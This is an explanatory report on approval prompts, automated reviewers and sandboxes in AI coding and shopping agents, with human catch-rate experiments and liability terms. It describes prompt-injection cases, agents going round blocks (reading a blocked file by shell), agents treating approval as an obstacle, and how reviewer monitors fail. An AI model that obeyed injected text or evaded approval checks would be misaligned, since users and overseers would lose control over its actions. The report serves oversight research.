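# Approval Prompts in AI Agents: Checkbox Compliance, Liability Shifting and Scores That Resist Gaming

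## Approval prompts in AI agents and how raters record them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. An approval prompt is a request that pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses a proposed action. Most agents on the market have some form of approval prompt. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found approval prompts in 15. Prompts are also easy to spot, which makes them attractive to raters, meaning researchers, buyers, regulators or anyone else who compares agents for safety.

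### From an instruction to an executed command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's log of internal incidents. A user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Some branches are on the user's machine, and others are on a server that colleagues share. The model cannot delete anything by itself. It produces a tool call, a structured request such as a command line, and the program around the model either runs the call or does not. The agent first lists the branches on the server, which changes nothing. After the program returns the list, the model proposes to delete every branch on the server whose name matches a pattern.

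What happens next depends on settings the user may have chosen weeks earlier or never looked at. A permission mode is a setting that determines which actions run freely, which need approval and which the program blocks. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, while in bypass mode it runs almost everything. The documentation for Anthropic's developer kit lists the checks in order. A matching deny rule blocks the call in every mode. The permission mode then approves whatever it covers, and after that an allow rule can approve the call. Only a call that is still unsettled goes to someone for a decision, so many calls can run without a prompt.

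An allow rule is a standing grant, which is a permission that covers future actions. Clicking "don't ask again" also creates one. A user who had once allowed all commands of the version-control program git would see no prompt for the deletion. The breadth of a grant matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats a rule that lets any Python command run as practically the same as allowing every command, since a Python script can do almost anything.

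A sandbox limits what a command can touch once it runs, whoever approved it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for the coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. By default, a local Codex session can write only inside the project folder and temporary folders, and it has no network access. Deleting a branch on a server would therefore require leaving the sandbox, which would trigger an approval prompt. Deleting a local branch would probably trigger one too, because Codex has only read access to the folder where git stores branches.

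Sandboxes are based on the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the access its task needs. Anthropic describes a violation of this principle inside the company, in which someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing and it tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. For the branch task, least privilege would mean credentials that can delete only the user's own branches, so a careless "yes" would do much less damage.

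When the prompt does appear, Wang and colleagues found that coding agents usually show the raw command, while some consumer products by default show little more than a question asking whether to allow the action. The user of the branch-cleaning agent would see a command containing a pattern, and would have to check separately whether a colleague's unfinished work matches it. If the user approves, the program runs the command, returns the output to the model, and the cycle starts again. If the user refuses, the program reports the refusal to the model, which may propose something else.

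The proposed action may not come from the user's request. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and the agent follows them as if they were part of its job. For example, a file in the same project might tell the agent to send login keys to an outside address. The user would then see a prompt to approve an upload in the middle of a task about branches, and the protection would depend on the user noticing that the upload was unrelated to the task.

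### Four designs in current products

The oldest and simplest design requires the user to approve each action, as in Claude Code's Manual mode. This gives the user control over nearly every step but constantly interrupts them. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single request to restructure a login module can trigger dozens of prompts.

Other products ask the user to approve a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and normally it edits no source code until the user accepts. Devin, another coding agent, pauses at a plan and again when the finished code is ready for review. People seem to engage more with plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action, and interprets the gap as a sign of closer scrutiny. That is plausible, but people also reject harmless plans that aren't what they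 wanted, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Accepting a plan in Claude Code also selects the permission mode for the work that follows, and one option lets an automated reviewer approve the individual steps. Approving a plan can therefore give standing permission for commands the agent has not yet written.

A third approach reserves prompts for high-risk steps. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, lets the company's personal agents, called dots, shop freely but requires the user to approve each payment. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, then confirms with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI also plans to add spending rules by amount, category and period, which would be standing grants.

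This design depends on what the developer counts as "high-risk". The biometric check is part of the Wallet, but a dot can also make approved purchases with payment details saved on a shop's website, according to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*. Similarly, Codex always asks for approval before a destructive call to a connected app if the tool is labelled "destructive", so that safeguard depends on whoever built the tool having labelled it correctly.

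The newest design replaces the person with a model or classifier that allows or blocks actions. Claude Code's version, auto mode, allows read-only tools and edits inside the project without review and sends most other actions to a classifier. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It has since become the built-in default for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, with some exceptions. A few months before the August change, Wang and colleagues had written that no deployed system trusted a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, which shows how quickly records of these features go out of date. Anthropic gives the branch deletion as an example of what the classifier should block, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

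Codex has an equivalent that users must switch on. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, and a second agent answers the requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI separates the roles because an agent optimised to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

Claude Code and Codex give their reviewers different information. Anthropic gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and it removes tool outputs because they may contain injected instructions. Codex's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool outputs, which give it more context but make it more exposed to injected instructions. Claude Code goes back to asking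 the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, while Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials or ten within the last fifty reviews. In Anthropic's own testing, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

Claude Code alone contains three of these designs, and a user can switch between them with a keystroke. "Has approval prompts" therefore describes the available options more than the agent's behaviour, which makes the feature awkward to record.

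### How the AI Agent Index records them

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published by Staufer, Feng and colleagues in February 2026, describes 30 widely used agents in 45 fields each, for a total of 1,350 entries. Twelve of the agents are chat applications with tools, five work through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 are business platforms for building agents. Seven of the researchers filled in the entries, each covering particular fields for all the agents to keep the entries consistent, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They used only public information: documentation, websites, demos, papers and governance documents. They ran no experiments on how the agents behave. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The entries describe the agents as of December 31, 2025.

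For the field on user approval requirements, annotators were to note which actions need explicit approval, whether an approval holds once or for all later actions, and whether the user can revoke it. The last two questions concern standing grants, but the published entry for Claude Code covers only the first, with a "yes" for running commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting folder. According to a neighbouring field, an auto-approve mode lets the agent take many steps without asking. Since August a new user would typically begin with the classifier, so the "yes" no longer describes what most people encounter first.

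The main counts are these:

| What the Index records | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer and command-line agents that ask before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands | 3 |
| Browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments | 4 |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
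| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No published results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |

The approval rows are divided by kind of approval, so adding them up does not give the total number of agents with prompts. Stop controls also vary in degree. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

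Staufer and colleagues checked eight safety fields for each of 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). The approval field belongs to a separate group on autonomy and control, so this count excludes it. The 56% figure slightly overstates how much information is missing, because one of the eight fields lists known incidents, and a blank there may only mean that nobody has reported any. Without that field, the share of blanks is about 54%, so the finding stands. Safety information would help most for highly autonomous agents, but only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

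The Index documents agents without ranking them. It gives no overall score and states that its case studies are neither endorsements nor critiques. "None found" in an entry means that Staufer and colleagues found no public information, which they distinguish from confirmed absence. The Index reports that Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the entries for Manus and Moonshot's agent each had information in one. These counts compare how much the companies have published, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for a safety ranking. Staufer and colleagues warn that selective citation of their work might lend legitimacy to inadequate safeguards.

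### The argument about what a prompt proves

A rater who sees that an agent has an approval prompt still doesn't know whether the prompt prevents harm. It does so only if a dangerous action triggers it, the user refuses, and the agent doesn't then reach the same result another way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 dangerous actions trigger a prompt and that users refuse one in six of those. The prompt then stops ten, or fewer if the agent gets around some refusals, yet the product earns the same "yes" in a table as one that stops ninety. The argument also includes the claims that users who approve without checking take on the blame, that permissive defaults can undo strict options, and that some documented controls never take effect. The result would be checkbox compliance, in which a control meets a list of requirements without achieving their purpose. Developers who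 know what earns credit would have reason to supply exactly that, which is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it. A given prompt may still work very well, but its presence alone is weak evidence either way.

### Three purposes of a prompt

Whether a prompt works also depends on its purpose. A prompt can stop harmful actions, leave users the decisions that are properly theirs even when no option is dangerous, and record who allowed what. Defenders and critics of prompts often have different purposes in mind, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

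ChatGPT Wallet does well on choice, since the buyer sees the shop, the goods and the price before paying. It also does well on records. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the record of each approval could help in later disputes. It does less well on harm, because the buyer will probably confirm a purchase from a fraudulent shop that looks genuine. The fingerprint then proves who approved the purchase but not that it was sound. OpenAI also cautions that an approved payment does not necessarily mean that the order went through.

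An automated reviewer can have the opposite profile, preventing harm without consulting anyone. For example, it may block a destructive command that a tired user would have approved. But many decisions matter to people without being dangerous. Tom's Guide advises users to make their dot show them the exact wording and recipients of every email before it sends anything. A classifier built to catch deletions and data leaks is not designed to stop a polite message that commits its sender to something they did not want.

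In an agent's records, "approved" can mean that a person read the request, that a person clicked without reading it, or that a rule approved it with nobody present. Codex can log whether each decision came from the user or from the configuration, which separates the last case from the other two. Export of these logs is off by default, and even when a team turns it on, the logs don't show whether the user read the request before approving it.

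## How often a prompt stops a dangerous action

Multiplying the three conditions for a prompt to prevent harm gives the share of dangerous actions that it stops:

protection = coverage × catch rate × share of refusals that hold

Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that reach a reviewer, either a person or a model. The catch rate is the share of those actions that the reviewer refuses. A refusal holds if the agent doesn't get around it.

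Suppose that 60% of an agent's dangerous actions trigger a prompt, users refuse 13.6% of those, and 95% of the refusals hold. The prompts then stop about 8% of dangerous actions (0.60 × 0.136 × 0.95 = 0.078). The 13.6% refusal rate was measured in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, and the other two figures are illustrative guesses.

The formula helps to locate the problem even though some of its inputs are guesses. A product of shares can't exceed its smallest factor, so the same users would stop only 13.6% of dangerous actions even if prompts covered every such action and every refusal held. If users refused 60% of dangerous requests, they would stop 34% of dangerous actions under the same guesses. One weakness is that the formula counts every dangerous action equally, so a prompt that stopped nine careless file edits and missed one wiped drive would score 90%.

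There is some evidence on the two guessed terms, but no good estimate of either. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that Manual mode asks before "most actions", but that doesn't establish what share of dangerous actions trigger a prompt, because the exempt actions could be more or less dangerous than the rest. On whether refusals hold, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which software blocked an agent's file-reading tool from opening a file and the agent read it with a shell command instead. Those blocks were automatic, but an agent could work around a user's "no" in the same way.

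### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

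The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The sampling margin of error for the human figure is about two percentage points.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

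| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Having a person check whatever the reviewer allowed would have raised the number of blocked commands in this experiment from 937 to 943. People caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two checks tended to fail on the same commands. Multiplying their miss rates as if they were independent would overstate how many dangerous commands they would block together.

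The testers also did worse later in sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. At a 5% refusal rate, protection in the worked example is about 3%. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If the testers who got that far were mostly those who had clicked quickly from the start, the rate would fall even if no one became less careful.

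A more serious reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the reviewer and published these results in the announcement that made it the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands. If they resembled the ones Anthropic designed the reviewer to block, 89% would overstate how well it catches other dangerous commands. In March 2026 Anthropic had tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In the same round of tests it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The reviewer's catch rate therefore ranged from 83% to 94.3% across the three tests, far above 13.6% in each.

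The testers' situation probably lowered the human figure. They had nothing of their own to lose, and approving a destructive command in a throwaway environment isn't necessarily foolish. Engineers working on their own company's servers would presumably look harder. People do sometimes catch dangerous actions, since some of the 52 real cases entered Anthropic's collection because an employee had refused the action. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were more clearly dangerous than many real ones. A more realistic setting could easily double the human catch rate, but it would be surprising if it closed a gap of 75 points.

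The comparison also lacks a false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that a reviewer refuses. Without one, a reviewer that refused everything would look perfect. In Anthropic's March test, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but there is no equivalent figure for the testers. Anthropic also conceded in its March post that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

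Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning harm on the level of deleting rows from a live production database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This agrees with the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, the manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, and a gap would appear even if both methods worked equally well.

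### Higher catch rates in other tests

People have done considerably better in other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 US residents who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions.

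Some of the remaining 40% may not be failures. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would be happy for an assistant to make it. Excluding it raises the catch rate to 68%. Of the seven actions, people most often refused a public post saying that the user was travelling, which 7 of the 34 approved.

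*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev), a less formal source, reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats. 35.2% of players caught every threat, but often by blocking many safe commands too; only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a study of office tasks, found that volunteers shown an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the requests that violated the user's instructions.

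| Test | People deciding | Share of requests that were dangerous or out of bounds | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding study with one planted command | 1,053 paid testers | one request per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Simulated day of errands, approving every action | 34 adults outside the software industry | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Browser game | players of over 40,000 games | about 34% | about 66% | no overall figure |
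| Office tasks, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |

In the last three tests, unlike the coding study, bad requests were frequent and deciding on requests was the participants' whole task. The game's players also knew they were looking for threats. In the coding study, a single bad request appeared without warning while the tester was working on something else, which is much closer to how people use agents. The participants, commands and prompt wording also differed, so it isn't possible to tell how much each factor contributed.

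Still, the contrast suggests that most people can recognise many dangerous requests when they are looking for them, so ignorance is unlikely to explain a catch rate of 13.6%. It also means that a developer could get a respectable catch rate by testing users on prompts of which half are dangerous.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

The approval rate is the share of all prompts that users approve, whether the actions are harmless or dangerous. It is much easier to collect than a catch rate because it requires no judgement about which actions were dangerous. Anthropic reported an approval rate for Claude Code of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. It acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users are approving prompts reflexively.

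A high approval rate is poor evidence that users approve requests without looking, though they may well do so. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a person who never looks approves 100%. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 times as often as the perfect reviewer.

The relationship is easy to write down. Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the catch rate and f the false-block rate. Then

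refusal rate = d × c + (1 − d) × f

If users refuse 3% of prompts and 0.1% of actions are dangerous (d = 0.001), the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%. Across that whole range, the false-block rate would only have to fall from 3.0% to 2.9% to keep the refusal rate at 3%. If the catch rate were 13.6%, fewer than one refusal in 200 would concern a dangerous action. In the rest, the agent might have been about to edit the wrong file, or the user might have changed their mind.

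A high approval rate is evidence that users miss dangerous requests only if such requests are common. If one request in ten were dangerous, a 3% refusal rate would mean that users caught at most 30% of the dangerous ones, but dangerous requests are probably rarer than that in ordinary coding sessions.

A rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is similarly ambiguous. Users could have become careless, the agent could have improved and proposed fewer unwanted actions, or the product could have changed which actions trigger a prompt. A low approval rate does not demonstrate vigilance either. In the scalex.dev game, players blocked a harmless command to delete old build files 45% of the time, and another harmless command that pointed a package manager at a company's internal server 59% of the time.

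### Approval fatigue and its rival

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is the most direct measurement of it for AI agents, and surveys of software workers also suggest it occurs. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true proportion is probably higher because people tend to overstate their diligence. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

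Many developers who carefully review the code that agents write still often approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who did so often ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or connected tools. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

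This makes some sense if careful code reviewers see the finished code as what they need to check. But a command can delete data or send out a password without leaving a trace in the code, so reviewing the code afterwards won't reveal it. Wu and colleagues did find one habit that seemed to carry over. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line listings of what changed) were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without scrutiny.

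Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which may affect both how many problems they hear about and how much they approve. Some other difference between the groups probably explains the association, since awareness is unlikely to make people careless. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that warning users about agents is enough to make them read prompts.

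*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on decades of research into automation in other fields to explain why attention declines. The user of an agent has to do their own work and supervise the agent at the same time. Automation bias leads people to accept a system's suggestions even when those suggestions are wrong. As the system does more, people also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The paper presents an argument and no new experiments, and much of its evidence comes from settings other than coding agents.

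An alternative explanation is that testers learn to expect harmless commands. A tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has fairly good evidence that the next one is harmless too, and can reasonably spend less effort checking it. This learning looks the same as fatigue from the outside, but the remedies differ. Breaks and shorter sessions would help tired testers, but those who had correctly learned that prompts are almost always pointless would start reading again only if the prompts became worth reading.

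Results from the scalex.dev game hint that people don't miss threats only because they have learned to expect harmless prompts. Players improved over the first few commands, but their miss rates rose towards the end of the game. Around a third of the commands were threats, so players had no reason to conclude that the prompts were harmless. But time was also running out, and players may have been rushing to fit in a few more answers.

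Showing users fewer prompts did not raise the catch rate in Yan's study. For a second group, a model settled eight of the 18 actions and left ten for the user, including all seven cases of overreach. These users blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that saw every action. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts to 10.9, and they approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. However, participants spent only about two minutes on decisions in total, which is probably too short for fatigue to build up. A fair test of whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions would need sessions of an hour or more.

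### Plans and single actions

Anthropic reports refusal rates of 39% for plans and 3% for single actions, and attributes the gap to closer scrutiny of plans. At least three other explanations are possible. If Anthropic's explanation is right, moving approval from actions to plans would be an easy improvement.

One possible explanation is that a plan bundles many actions, and a user may reject the whole plan because of one step. If each step had an independent 3% chance of leading the user to reject the plan, a plan with 16 steps would be rejected 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39). Real steps aren't independent, and the number 16 was chosen to fit, so the calculation shows only that the gap could arise without users paying extra attention.

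Another explanation is that people reject harmless plans to steer the agent, and data from real sessions support this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back on about 46% of the agent's responses by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They interrupted the agent while it was still working in roughly 4% to 5% of turns. This is nearly the same tenfold gap, even though the study did not compare approval prompts. People seem to object to finished work much more often than they interrupt an agent mid-task, whatever the interface.

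When Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

Self-selection may also contribute. Some of the people who see plans chose plan mode themselves, presumably because they want to review the agent's approach before it starts. Their refusals are weak evidence of how other users would respond to a plan.

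People may still be scrutinizing plans more closely, and it would be odd if a page of readable prose got no more attention than a line of shell code. Most likely all of these explanations are partly true. But the 39% is a refusal rate and, like the 97%, doesn't measure how many of the dangerous plans people refuse. Finding out would take an experiment like Anthropic's, with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

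Reading a plan carefully protects the user only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. But an agent that meets an obstacle halfway through may do something that wasn't in the plan, and by then the user has already made their most careful decision about what to approve.

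### What a prompt leaves out

Even a person who reads every word of a prompt may be unable to tell that the action is dangerous.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from the issue pages of software projects, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. In 158 reports, someone had suffered harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. Of the reports that made clear whether the files were recoverable, 40% described loss that the user couldn't fully undo.

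User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. In the formula, the 80 are failures of coverage because no person saw the action. Zhong and colleagues argue that people switch prompts off because they get so many unhelpful ones. That seems plausible, and some of the reports describe it, but we can't tell from a collection of reports how often it happens.

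The collection can't provide a catch rate either, because people write reports when something goes wrong. A user who reads a prompt, refuses it and carries on has nothing to report. The 31 cases illustrate how prompts fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

Those prompts all showed a command instead of its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking request to run a setup script. Approving it authorises whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't display. A request to build a project also looks innocuous, but if an attacker has tampered with one of the packages it relies on, the build may quietly read the user's login keys. Some prompts do contain everything, but as a long chain of shell code that few people could interpret in a few seconds.

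In the scalex.dev game, players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a machine. They missed `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time. This command runs whatever the project's settings file has stored under the name "analyze", which in the game was a command that sent data to an outside server. Players could see the stored command in the agent's history just above the prompt, but that was evidently not enough for most of them to catch the attack. Across three commands of this type, players missed 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that steal data or run hostile code.

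Researchers had identified both difficulties long before AI agents. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions that apps requested at installation. Two years earlier, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell had found that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effectiveness of a browser security warning depends strongly on its design, according to a summary by Hossain and colleagues. Salerno and colleagues likewise conclude from this literature that the presentation of a warning changes how people respond, and that repeated exposure reduces their attention. Low catch rates are therefore partly due to the prompt itself, which developers can change.

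Hossain and colleagues tested how much better an approval prompt for an agent could be, focusing on actions that are harmless on their own but complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. Even a perfectly attentive user can't see the violation in an ordinary prompt, because the only sign of it is what the agent did several steps earlier.

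The experiment had 80 volunteers, divided equally among four versions of the prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that violated the user's instructions. The first version gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the outcome. It quoted the original restriction, showed the exact transfer, and stated that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but it left the verdict to the user.

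| Version of the prompt | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The catch rate rose from 45% to 76%. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts reduced wrongly approved requests by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this gain is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With 20 people per version, only a very large effect would have produced a clear result. The better prompts also led people to refuse slightly more legitimate requests, so some of the gain may come from general wariness.

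For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the reorganised prompt made no difference. Users approved 7 out of 30 whether they saw the full log or the summary. The design was most needed for these cases, although the numbers are too small to conclude much. Half of all requests were violations, so the study shows what people can do with good information when they expect trouble. This leaves open whether they would still read the summary after 50 harmless requests, and Hossain and colleagues say that habituation would become the main risk when violations are rare.

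Informative prompts also take longer to answer. At 33 seconds per decision, 50 of them would take nearly 28 minutes, compared with about 14 minutes for the short version. Few users would put up with that. Informative prompts are likely to work only in products that show very few of them and handle routine cases another way.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that produces the summaries, a monitor that records where each file's contents came from. It raised an alert for 89% of 120 staged violations. They then let it block actions without human involvement. For one of their two test agents, this reduced successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell only slightly, from 104 to 100 out of 120. But the monitor needs a full record of the agent's actions, and when the researchers withheld part of it, the monitor detected only 64% of the violations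 that built up over several steps.

A system can also ask the user after the command has run, when its effects are known. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of files the agent added, altered or deleted instead of a series of commands. The agent also sees the effects and can reverse its own mistakes. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and corrected the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less.

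This removes the need to predict what a command will do, but someone still has to read the list at the end, and the tests didn't measure how well people do that. It also works only for changes that the software can reverse. Once an agent has read a password and sent it somewhere, no file system can undo that, so YoloFS still requires approval before the agent opens sensitive files.

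## How a prompt moves responsibility to the user, and when the law allows it

A prompt that fails to stop a dangerous action still creates a record that the user said yes. Liability shifting means using terms, warnings or approval records to make the user bear the blame or cost of an agent's error. A company may do this on purpose, or it may be a side effect of a control the company added for good reasons. Either way, the shift only works if a court, bank or regulator accepts it, and they sometimes have good reason not to.

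### Contract terms

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since October 8, 2025, define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as operating software or interacting with other systems. The terms make users responsible for "all Actions". Users also accept that an action may not work as they intended and that they shouldn't rely on one without checking it independently.

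Anthropic also limits its total liability to $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. Someone on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $120, even if the agent had wiped irreplaceable files. The indemnity clause requires users to cover Anthropic's losses from their use of the service. If an agent sent a defamatory email and the person defamed sued Anthropic, the company could ask the user to pay. The liability limit applies only as far as the law allows.

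None of these clauses mentions approval, so users are responsible for an action whether they read a prompt, clicked through it or never saw one. This weakens the simplest liability-shifting argument, because the contract moves responsibility before any prompt appears. The prompt matters more when the contract doesn't settle the dispute, because the approval is then evidence about what the user did. This happens when a court won't enforce a clause or when the user's dispute is with someone else, such as a bank.

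Meta's terms for Muse, its personal agent, differ by country. El Balad's *بوليتيكو*, an Arabic account of a Politico comparison, reports that the US terms cap Meta's liability at $250, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and fraud. The terms also exclude liability for losses from the agent's unintended, mistaken or unauthorised actions, as far as the law allows. Read literally, that exclusion would cover losses from an action the user had just refused.

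The UK terms don't cap Meta's liability, which depends on whether it used reasonable skill and care. Meta revised the terms after weeks of talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, says in LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* that the changes made the terms fairer. British users still accept that Muse's output can be inaccurate and that its actions may not finish as intended, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026). The two countries' terms probably differ more because of law and regulators than because of the agent.

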